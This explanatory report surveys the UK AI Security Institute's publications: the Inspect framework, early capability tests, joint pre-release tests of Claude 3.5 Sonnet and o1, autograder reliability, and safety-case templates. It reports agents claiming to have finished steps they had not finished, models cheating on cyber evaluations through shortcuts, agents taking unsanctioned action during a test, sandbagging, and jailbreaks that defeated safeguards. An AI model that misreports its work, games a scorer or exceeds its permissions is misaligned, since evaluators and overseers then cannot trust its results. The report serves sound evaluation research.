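# The UK AI Safety Institute's research blog and technical publications, 2024 to 2025

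## The institute's website, the Inspect software and the first test results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) for abilities that could do serious harm, and publishes some of its findings. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, and the new name may or may not have meant a new direction. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, explained that the government was turning its Frontier AI Taskforce into a more permanent body. The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The tech investor Ian Hogarth chaired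 AISI in its first year, and Oliver Ilott was its first director. Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser, became director in August 2026, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By then the government had scrapped DSIT, and AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out the institute's three initial jobs: evaluating advanced systems before and after release, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. AISI is not a regulator. It chooses which models to test by estimating their risk from factors such as the computing power used to train them and how widely available they will be. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported a common worry that AISI's role is too limited, because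 it has no legal power over the companies and its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained.

### When the website began, and what is on it

The best evidence for when AISI's website launched is its *Fourth progress report* (2024), dated 20 May, in which Hogarth called the site a "brand-new website". Six posts in the blog's index have earlier dates, the oldest 5 February, but AISI seems to have moved older material to the new site and kept the original dates. The "approach to evaluations" of 9 February first appeared on gov.uk, the government's general website, and the progress report of 5 February is also on gov.uk.

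AISI's blog index has 23 posts for 2024 and 33 for 2025, though twelve of these are undated and can be assigned to a year only by their place in the list. The site labels 17 of the 2024 posts and 9 of the 2025 posts "Organisation", and gives the other 6 and 24 technical labels. These labels exaggerate the shift from announcements to research, because the 2024 "Organisation" posts include AISI's first test results, the release of its testing software, the later collection of ready-made tests, and the reports on two models it tested before their release. Counting those five posts as technical brings the 2024 figure to at least 11. AISI has also changed its filing over time, since an older category page has several of the same posts under research. The site keeps its papers in a separate section, so the blog is only a partial guide to AISI's output.

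### Inspect

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Inspect is AISI's software for running evaluations on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. It sends the questions, collects the answers and marks them, following the same procedure for every model.

The documentation for AISI's *Inspect* divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with one column for the input and another for the target, which is either the right answer or guidance for marking. One example is based on a psychological test of whether a person can keep track of what others believe. Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the question is where Hannah will look for it (target: "pantry"). The solver, which turns the input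 into an answer, can be a single call to the model or, as in this example, a chain of steps in which the model reasons, answers and then criticises its own answer. The scorer compares the result with the target. This example uses another model call for the marking because a model can phrase "the pantry" in many ways.

Tests of agents fit the same pattern. An agent is a model that acts in steps using software tools, and the scaffold is the software that gives it those tools. The current guide, where AISI names Meridian Labs as co-developer, has a worked example with a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise whose solution is a hidden string of text. The solver is now a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command and reads the output until it submits an answer or reaches a limit of 30 messages. The commands run in a sealed-off container so that they cannot affect the machine outside.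 The scorer only needs to check whether the submitted answer contains the string.

The blog dates the release of Inspect to 21 April 2024. The UK government announced the release publicly on 10 May in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), which gives that day as the first on which outsiders could get the software. The later date is safer to use.

Hogarth gave two reasons in the announcement for giving away the testing software: collaboration on safety testing needs "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations", and AISI owed something back to the open-source AI projects that had inspired it. In the progress report ten days later, he added that open code could help coordinate work across borders and institutions. Shared software also makes scores easier to compare, because if two laboratories test the same model with different home-made software, a gap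 between their scores may come from the software.

Inspect is a framework for running tests, and for its first six months users had to supply the tests themselves. On 13 November 2024 AISI released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests covering coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, safeguards, reasoning and general knowledge. Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute helped to build it. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that each organisation had been writing its own version of the same public tests, which duplicated work and meant that nobody reviewed anyone else's code. The agent tests probably gained most, because they had been slow and fiddly to set up and now ran with one command.

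Others did adopt the software. In June 2026 AISI counted more than 240 contributors to Inspect and over 200 evaluations in the collection. It also reported that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had dropped its own framework in favour of Inspect after a three-month trial. AISI supplied these figures and chose the example, but Apollo's decision to abandon its own tool is fairly strong evidence of use.

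### The first results, May 2024

On 20 May 2024 AISI published its first technical post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*, with results from tests it had run in April. It tested five publicly available LLMs, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The results show how AISI worked at the start, but they are long out of date as a description of AI. By 2026 AISI was finding that the length of security tasks models could finish alone doubled every few months.

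AISI tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag tasks: 83 public ones written for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students, and 10 that its own experts wrote and kept private. The best models solved more than half of the school tasks. On the university set they managed some reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its finished file) but made no progress on the other kinds of problem. AISI included the private tasks to check for memorisation, since a model may have seen a public task and its solution in its training data. Scores on the private set were comparable, and AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results. That seems right, but with only ten private tasks, each success moves the score by ten percentage points, so the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

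The chemistry and biology test had over 600 private questions written by experts, with free-text answers. Some questions were written as if by a novice and contained a misconception that the model had to notice. The people in the comparison group had PhDs or relevant work experience, and they could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as these experts. Green was marginally weaker, and Yellow gave more answers that earned only partial credit. AISI also had an earlier measurement, in which accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

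The term "PhD-level" needs care because the comparison used few experts. Two answered the basic biology questions, three each answered the advanced chemistry and laboratory automation questions, and eleven split the advanced biology questions between them. This is enough to show that the models were in the same range as a few competent people, but it is weak evidence about the profession and no evidence that a model's answer would help anyone do something in a laboratory. Testing that requires measuring uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using the system. AISI wrote in the same post that it was running controlled trials to measure uplift.

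AISI sorted the agent tasks by how long a skilled software engineer would need. Short tasks took under an hour, for example fixing a fault on a Linux machine, and long ones took from four to twenty hours. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and AISI's text is inconsistent about whether it attempted the long ones. On short tasks the models made small mistakes such as syntax errors. On long ones they often made a good plan but then failed to test their work, and sometimes reported a step as done when it wasn't.

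The results may partly reflect the set-up as well as the models. AISI's scaffold scored 25% on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, while the best scaffold then listed scored 32%, so somewhat better tools existed. Attempts also ended after a fixed amount of text, which was 10 million tokens (word fragments) for a long task. In 2026 AISI published evidence that raising such caps changes the capability it measures, so the score of zero on long tasks applies only to attempts within that limit.

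The worst results were for safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. AISI tested four of the five models and found all four highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. In five attempts at each question, every model complied at least once with almost every harmful question. Without jailbreaks, most models usually refused, though Green complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions. The jailbreaks did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers may well have been correct too. AISI's later work on safeguards starts from these results.

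These percentages can't be compared across the four areas, because AISI counted success differently in each. A security task counted as solved if the model managed it at least once in three attempts, a measure known as pass@3. Science scores were averages over five runs, and scores on short agent tasks were averages over ten. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of solving it at least once in three. Pass@3 is useful for some dangers because an attacker can try again, but a model that solved "more than half of the school tasks" by this measure is less reliable than the phrase suggests.

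### Who marks the answers

Five models answered 600 free-text questions five times each, producing some 15,000 answers, far too many for experts to mark. AISI instead used an autograder, a language model that marks another model's answers against written guidance, and checked its marks against those of human experts. Of the answers that the experts judged incorrect, the autograder marked less than 1% as correct. The two agreed much less on which answers deserved partial credit. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two markers, was 0.52 between the autograder and the experts, and 0.8 between human experts.

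Kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

As a hypothetical example, if the autograder and an expert gave the same mark to 76% of answers, and marks assigned at random in the same proportions would match on 50%, kappa would be (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52. With the same chance level, two experts would have to agree on 90% of answers to reach 0.8.

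The figure of under 1% means the autograder hardly ever marked a wrong answer as right, but AISI gave no matching figure for right answers marked wrong. Yellow's result is less certain because the model stood out for its high share of partial marks, the category on which the autograder and the humans agreed least. The effect was statistically strong, but a significance test takes the marks as given, so it would not reveal any bias in the autograder against Yellow's style.

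In September 2024 AISI published a fuller account of how it builds such tests, *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen. It replaced kappa with Krippendorff's alpha, which suits marks that have an order. Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "correct" and "partially correct" as heavily as one between "correct" and "incorrect", whereas alpha can give the first less weight. On finished question sets, alpha was typically 0.75 to 0.90. AISI had continued to improve the autograder after the May tests, but some of the rise from the earlier 0.52 may come from the change of measure.

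More importantly, AISI began to check the autograder routinely. When a new model was much more capable than earlier ones, or came from an unfamiliar family, experts typically marked 50 of its answers in each question set, and AISI compared their marks with the autograder's. It did this because an autograder that marks a weak model's answers accurately may fail on a stronger model's. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also separated the questions a model got wrong from those it declined to answer, which matters when measuring what a model can do. They used separate sets of questions for elicitation (adjusting prompts and tools to bring out the most a model can do) and for the final test, so that the tuning could not inflate the score.

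When the human comparison group received a bonus for each correct answer, some participants typed a short wrong answer to hard questions and moved on. Such low-effort answers weaken the human baseline and make the model look better by comparison. For large experiments, AISI began asking colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme before using it.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen checked whether autograders favoured their own output and found no sign of it. They noted that other researchers had found such a bias when marking was more subjective, and AISI's detailed marking guidance may explain the difference. AISI's 2025 post *LLM judges on trial* gave the problem more weight. It cites studies in which autograders gave higher marks to models of their own family or to longer answers, and concludes that evaluators have to test an autograder afresh for each task. This matters to users of Inspect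 because, in one of the guide's examples, the model under test marks its own answers unless the user names another grader.

The paper behind that post, by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, estimates the quality of the model and the habits of the grader together, from the same marks. In its simplest form the method assumes a hidden continuous score behind each mark:

hidden score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

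Here "grader" is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the human, and "model" is +1 for one LLM and −1 for the other. The method also estimates the cutpoints that divide the hidden scale into the marks 1 to 10. If β₁ were −0.5 (an invented value), the autograder would be one unit below the human on the hidden scale, and its odds of giving any particular mark or lower would be about 2.7 times the human's. A term for each pairing of grader and model shows whether a grader favours a particular model, and a term for answer length shows whether longer answers get extra credit. The method is Bayesian, so it gives each estimate as a range of plausible values.

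This approach adds an explanation of why graders disagree, which kappa and alpha don't give. In one of the paper's examples, alpha is below zero, or worse than chance, which would normally be a reason to reject the autograder. But the estimates show that the human graders give higher marks across the board, and agreement rises substantially after Dubois and colleagues subtract each grader's average leaning. The 0.52 from May 2024 could have come from a consistently strict autograder, which is easy to correct for, or from an erratic one, which is not.

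All the examples use simulated data, so the paper demonstrates a method but doesn't show how biased AISI's own autograders were. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) still listed self-preference and sensitivity to prompt wording as concerns in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the research organisation RAND.

### What AISI declined to claim

The May 2024 post identifies the models only by colour, so outside researchers could not repeat the tests on Purple or find out whether Green's developer had fixed anything. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model. AISI also wrote that its work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". In February it had likewise left release decisions to the companies, and it had kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. By November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and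 Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that these tests were not "government safety certificates" and that some results would stay unpublished because they contained sensitive material.

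## Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release

The five models in the May 2024 tests were already public. Testing a model before release is harder because evaluators have little time and depend on the developer for access. AISI explained how it meant to do this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, posted on 24 October 2024. Two days earlier, the American company Anthropic had released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. AISI had tested it beforehand with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two institutes published their results for Claude on 19 November and for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, on 18 December.

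### The plan

AISI's plan has three tiers of testing, and a worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard testing takes another one to two weeks and adds manual work on prompts and tools, new attacks on the safeguards and some probing by experts. Elevated testing takes several weeks and can include studies of uplift. AISI described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. The approach depends on the lighter tests detecting what the later tiers would find, because a dangerous ability that the automated tests miss won't trigger further testing. AISI listed this as an open question.

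To save time, AISI's researchers write and approve their methods and a draft of the report before they get the model. The draft covers the tasks, the scoring, the baselines and the kind of headline claim to expect. It leaves the final prompts and tool settings open, since these depend on the model. Fixing the analysis early also makes it harder for researchers to pick the most striking analysis after seeing the results. As with its question sets, AISI tunes its prompts and tools on one set of tasks and tests on another.

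AISI asks developers for a version of the model trained only to be helpful, alongside the version due for release, and for the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further. It also asks for technical discussions with the developer's staff, the company's own test results and guarantees that the company won't log the tests. To get more time, AISI was considering doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model, though nobody had settled how similar a proxy must be to the final model.

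### The agent and the security tasks

The US AISI and UK AISI report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) describes the same kind of agent loop as the Inspect guide. At each step, the software sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far, then runs the command the model proposes. For security tasks, the tools included a command line, Python, a file editor and Ghidra, a program for analysing compiled software.

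AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks. Fifteen came from a public competition. Security specialists inside and outside AISI wrote the other 32, which AISI kept private. The prompts were short. For example, one gave the flag's address and asked the model to find it.

Experts rated the tasks' difficulty from 0 to 6, where 6 is the skill of a well-resourced state. A "technical non-expert" (level 1) is someone like a software engineer who knows little about security. An apprentice (level 2) has one to three years of professional experience, and a practitioner (level 3) has three to ten. Most tasks were rated easy, with 29 at non-expert level and 14 at apprentice level. AISI did not guarantee that the tasks resemble the real work of people at each level, so a model that solves an apprentice task can't necessarily do an apprentice's job.

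The main security score is Pass@10, which is even more lenient than the pass@3 used in the May tests. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt has about an even chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts.

### The results

The table gives AISI's own results from the two reports. The security scores are Pass@10, and the other two rows are average success rates for single attempts.

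| Tasks | Claude, November | Best other model, November | o1, December | Best other model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Security, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In November, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored closest to the new one on security and software. The new version's two-point lead on software engineering is an average over six groups of tasks, and the gap varied a lot between them. On one task, building a fake service that steals users' access keys, the success rate fell from 50% for the June version to 20% for the new one. Without that task, the new version would average 75% and the June version 66%. A low score on such a task could come from refusal as easily as from inability.

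o1 has two apprentice scores because the US AISI and UK AISI report on o1 (2024) contradicts itself. In its summary, o1 scores 46%, level with the best other model. In its results section, o1 scores 36% and the model on 46% is the upgraded Claude. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), the official short version, also has 36% against 46%. So 36% is very probably right, and the other figure looks like a copying error.

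But the same Claude model had scored 36% a month earlier, on a set that was also described as 47 tasks, 15 public and 32 private. The o1 report contains no explanation for the rise. The number of apprentice tasks had dropped from 14 to 13, and since 5 out of 14 is 36% and 6 out of 13 is 46%, one more success and one fewer task would be enough to explain it. The institutes had also adapted their agents between the two tests. Some of the December percentages don't match the stated number of tasks: 36% of 13 is 4.7 tasks, and three models supposedly scored 60% on a group of three tasks. Claude's score rose ten points in a month although the model hadn't changed, and o1 trailed it by no more than ten points.

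Another reason to be careful with o1's scores is that the early version the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes had to add ways for the agent to recover from errors. On a group of tasks with deliberately faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its preview version. Leaving that group out would raise o1's software average from 50% to 54% and barely change Claude's. The tool problems may well have lowered o1's other scores too.

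US AISI's security tests also ranked o1 and Claude differently, so which model was better at hacking depended on the choice of tasks. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 competition tasks. o1 solved 45% of them, including every task that any other model solved and three more in cryptography. The best other model solved 35%.

### What fourteen tasks can show

Both reports give standard errors. For Claude's 36% on 14 apprentice tasks:

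standard error = √(0.36 × 0.64 / 14) ≈ 0.13

The standard error on Claude's 36% score is 13 percentage points, larger than its seven-point lead over its predecessor, which scored 29%. The new model solved five tasks and its predecessor solved four. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than the separate error bars suggest. But if the new model solved the same four tasks plus one more, the standard error of the seven-point gap would also be seven points.

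The standard error also reflects only how the score might change with a different selection of similar tasks, not how it might change with a different agent design. The institutes had tuned their November agents mainly for the two Claude models, which made sense for avoiding underestimates of Claude but makes the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair. The tuning and test tasks were also not fully separate. AISI fixed some severe errors in its security agent after running the full test, and its tuning set for software consisted of variants of test tasks.

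AISI's manual probing helps here because it doesn't depend on counting tasks. Its staff gave Claude help on tasks it had failed. On one, Claude found two of the three weaknesses, but hints did not get it past the third. On another, it could not write a working attack even with the right strategy and some skeleton code. These are only a handful of tasks, but they suggest that Claude's failures were not all near misses.

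In May 2025 AISI published a statistical method for data like these. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, start from the fact that test results are nested: attempts belong to tasks, tasks to skill areas, and areas to broader domains. Ten attempts at one task are not ten independent pieces of evidence about a model's skill in general. Simple averages throw this structure away. HiBayES keeps it, and in its basic form it models the chance p that an attempt succeeds:

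log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

Each X records something about the attempt, such as the model, the domain or the amount of reasoning allowed, and each β measures how much that shifts the odds. In the hierarchical version, the β values for related areas come from a shared distribution, and the method estimates their spread from the data. Estimates for an area with few tasks therefore also draw on data from the other areas, which statisticians call partial pooling.

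For example, Claude failed all four network tasks above non-expert level, but 0% is an implausible estimate of its true success rate. Suppose its rate on comparable tasks in other areas was 36%, and that this rate is given the same weight as four more tasks (an invented figure). The pooled estimate is then (0 + 4 × 0.36) / (4 + 4) = 18%. HiBayES works out the weight from the data and gives a range of plausible success rates instead of a single number. As the evaluators add network tasks, the results from other areas count for less.

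Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and they argue that ranges matter most near a safety threshold. If the threshold is 25%, it makes little sense to call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous. The method takes extra work because the user has to choose starting assumptions and check that the calculation has settled. Pooling can also mislead if the areas have less in common than the statistical model assumes. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) later compared four methods and found that those that ignore nesting can produce spurious differences between models.

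### Why a model failed

Better statistics can't recover an ability that the test never brought out. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), AISI cites research in which better prompts, tools and scaffolds improved a model as much as increasing its training compute five to twenty times would have. The protocol is a checklist for researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot, fix glaring failures and report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. AISI doesn't measure how much the checklist helps in the post, but the trouble with o1's tools shows why it wanted a protocol.

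AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) is about reading transcripts of what agents did. The underlying study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), covers nine models from two unnamed developers. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 private security tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts in total, some as long as a novel. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

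The transcripts showed that some failures had little to do with ability. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts because it kept refusing. It usually did this by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve those tasks. Three other models tended to give up partway and ask an imaginary user for help, or announce that the task was impossible. Two were set to reason at length but hardly did so.

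These problems can distort trends as well as single scores. If older models gave up more readily than newer ones, part of the apparent growth in skill is growth in persistence. But one of the two newest models triggered its developer's usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts, so its 55% score may also be too low. AISI did not measure how many of the failures better prompts would have prevented. NIST, AISI and other evaluators later wrote a paper that sets out the steps for building and checking tools for this kind of review.

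### What AISI withheld, and what it could not demand

AISI withheld its own biology findings on both models, so the biology chapters contain only US AISI's results. Only the Claude report has a section on safeguards. The developers received the findings before release, but the Claude report came out four weeks after the model, and the o1 report 13 days after. OpenAI's safety report on o1, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentions the institutes' tests but does not include the results.

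In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised AISI's reliance on voluntary access and pointed to the limits of testing models to establish safety. AISI largely agrees about the limits of testing, and said in *Early lessons* that it did not certify models as safe because the science was still "too nascent". It defended the tests as a way to check companies' claims, help developers improve their safeguards and keep the government informed.

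These benefits don't answer the point about access, because each depends on companies agreeing to be tested. AISI still described its 2025 security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" in its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted their models but objected that the British and American institutes use different tests. The disagreement over o1 and Claude gives that objection some support, but it is also a reason to have more than one set of tests, since either institute alone would have given a misleadingly simple ranking.

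### How the measurements aged

Later models soon surpassed these scores. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best models' success rate on apprentice-level security tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by December 2025. These rates are averages over attempts, a stricter measure than the Pass@10 used for Claude's 36%, so comparing them directly would understate the progress. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

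The report also measures progress by how long tasks would take a human expert. The length of security tasks that models could finish with a 50% chance grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled about every eight months and called that doubling time an upper bound, so growth may have been faster. On software tasks that take a person over an hour, models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

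AISI also published some of its biology findings in aggregate. Models passed its PhD-level baseline on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored about 60% above it. The human experts scored only 38% on these questions, which AISI designed to be hard. The aggregate results do not show how Claude or o1 did in the withheld tests.

AISI acknowledged in the report that it may generally underestimate what models can do. It found that the best outside scaffolds in late 2024, when AISI was testing Claude and o1 with its own basic agent loop, raised success on a public software test by almost 40% compared with a basic loop. The gain might have been smaller on security tasks, but the joint reports probably understated what a skilled user could get from the models.

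In 2026 AISI revised its assessment again, in posts listed in its blog index. Raising the cap on computing power during a test changed both the scores and the apparent speed of progress. The doubling time for security tasks had also shortened, and recent models had exceeded the earlier trends. Both findings suggest that the older scores and forecasts were too low.

Evaluation scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The scorer checks only for the flag, so an agent that gets it by a shortcut scores as well as one that solves the task as intended. Evaluators therefore now need to read the transcripts of successes as well as failures. AISI also disclosed in 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned action during one of its routine cyber tests, and it has since changed the security of its evaluations.

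## Safety cases and the evaluation of misuse safeguards

To decide whether to release a model, a company needs both test results and an argument connecting them to the decision. From August 2024, AISI worked on what this argument should contain, borrowing the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases at AISI*, published on 23 August 2024, uses the definition in the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use and environment.

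At the time, AISI considered capability tests sufficient for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because they could show that existing models lacked the abilities such a disaster would require. Once a model has those abilities, the developer must show that something else prevents the harm. AISI thought that nobody yet understood AI safety well enough to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024.

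AISI proposed safety case "sketches", which set out the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need, with guesses where nobody has run the experiments. Critics can find flaws in a detailed argument more easily than in a general one, but the guesses make a sketch harder to apply elsewhere. AISI later wrote sketches for alignment methods, including *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It also warned that when a red team (people who attack a system to test it) fails to break a safeguard, this is reassuring only if the team was capable and had good reason to try.

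### The inability template

In November 2024 AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a template for the simplest kind of safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to create unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. According to AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, people already rely on this argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template makes each step of the argument explicit and includes a place for "defeaters", or reasons why a step might fail.

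The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they don't think anyone can reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI yet. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so for those the developer relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and a procedure for taking the model offline. The two defeaters are that the harm may come faster than the response and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

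For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, on the assumption that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is more plausible for people than for AI systems, whose abilities are less even, as the conflicting rankings of o1 and Claude suggest.

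Next, the developer picks proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack, here one set of capture-the-flag tasks on finding weaknesses and another on exploiting them. Each set needs a threshold score above which the AI would count as raising a non-expert to the level of a security apprentice. To set the thresholds, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search. Experiments are the best way to find out, although study volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

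Finally, the developer runs the evaluations and argues that the scores are close to the best the model can do. A score can be too low because of poor elicitation, or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on examples of successful work gives some protection against both problems, but a hostile state may have better examples than the evaluators.

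The template treats every claim as either true or false, so small doubts can add up unnoticed. In a hypothetical case that depends on ten independent claims, a developer who is 95% confident in each should be only about 60% confident (0.95¹⁰) that all ten hold. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future work attach probabilities to the claims.

AISI considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities. As scores approach the threshold, it matters more whether the tests reflect real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. At that point the developer needs further arguments, for example about safeguards. In November 2024, Claude's score of 36% on apprentice tasks already had too wide a margin of error to show with any confidence that the model was below a threshold of, say, 40%.

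### Safety frameworks and the five principles

By February 2025, many developers had safety frameworks, which are policies that describe which dangers they will test for and how they will respond. A framework covers all of a company's models in general terms. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues propose writing a safety case to check whether a particular model meets the framework. The writer would send the case to a red team, which would either reject it with comments or pass it to the decision-maker. Staff could also use the case later, for example to check whether it had allowed for a jailbreak that someone posted on social media.

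*Safety Cases*, the accompanying paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, links the method to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at the Seoul summit in 2024. But Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case. They list basic open questions, including how to word the top claim and how to quantify confidence in the argument. Companies' safety frameworks are also a weak foundation for safety cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025 and noted that many of the measures were voluntary. It cited a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently.

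AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from 4 February 2025, deals with the part of the argument that the inability template leaves out. It has five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind.
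2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep dangerous people off the system, and others keep these defences working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red teams and automated tests, and get third parties to collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

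None of the five steps sets a pass mark, so a developer could follow them all and still not know whether safeguards that resist a red team for ten hours are strong or weak.

### The example safety case

AISI tried to fill this gap on 29 May 2025 with *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. The paper describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could give real help with some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, which rules out an inability argument. The top claim is instead that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount T of expected harm. The would-be misusers are novices with less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means more than two weeks of trying.

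The developer first estimates how much time the safeguards add for such a person. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. For each red team member, the developer records how many requests the assistant has answered after a given amount of time, with partial credit for partly useful answers. Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so instead of banning members, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how hard it is to regain access after a ban.

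This time estimate then goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. One curve, p(t), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it. A distribution, f(t), describes how long people are willing to keep going. With a attempts a year and damage D from each success, the expected annual harm is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift. To get the curve for the protected assistant, it starts with the curve for the unprotected one and moves each point later in time:

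p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a person needs answered, Q is how many they can make per unit of time, and E(r) is the time lost to the safeguards. The person reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some people will have given up by then. (The paper's printed formula for the world without an assistant uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake, since the uplift would then be negative.)

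To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose there are 100 attempts a year, half lasting 4 weeks and half lasting 20. Each cell gives the success rate and the expected number of successes.

| Attempts | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lasting 4 weeks | 0%, or 0 | 2%, or 1 | 0.5%, or 0.25 |
| 50 lasting 20 weeks | 2%, or 1 | 6%, or 3 | 3%, or 1.5 |
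| Total successes | 1 | 4 | 1.75 |

Safeguards reduce the assistant's uplift from three extra successes a year to 0.75, a cut of three quarters. If the threshold were one extra success a year, the developer could release the assistant with these safeguards.

Now suppose that the experts had expected 200 attempts instead of 100. Everything doubles, the uplift becomes 1.5, and the developer can't release the assistant, although the red team's results are exactly the same. Most of the inputs are expert estimates of this kind:

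| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Expert estimate |
| Damage per success | Expert estimate |
| Time people will spend | Expert estimate |
| Success curve without an assistant | Expert estimate |
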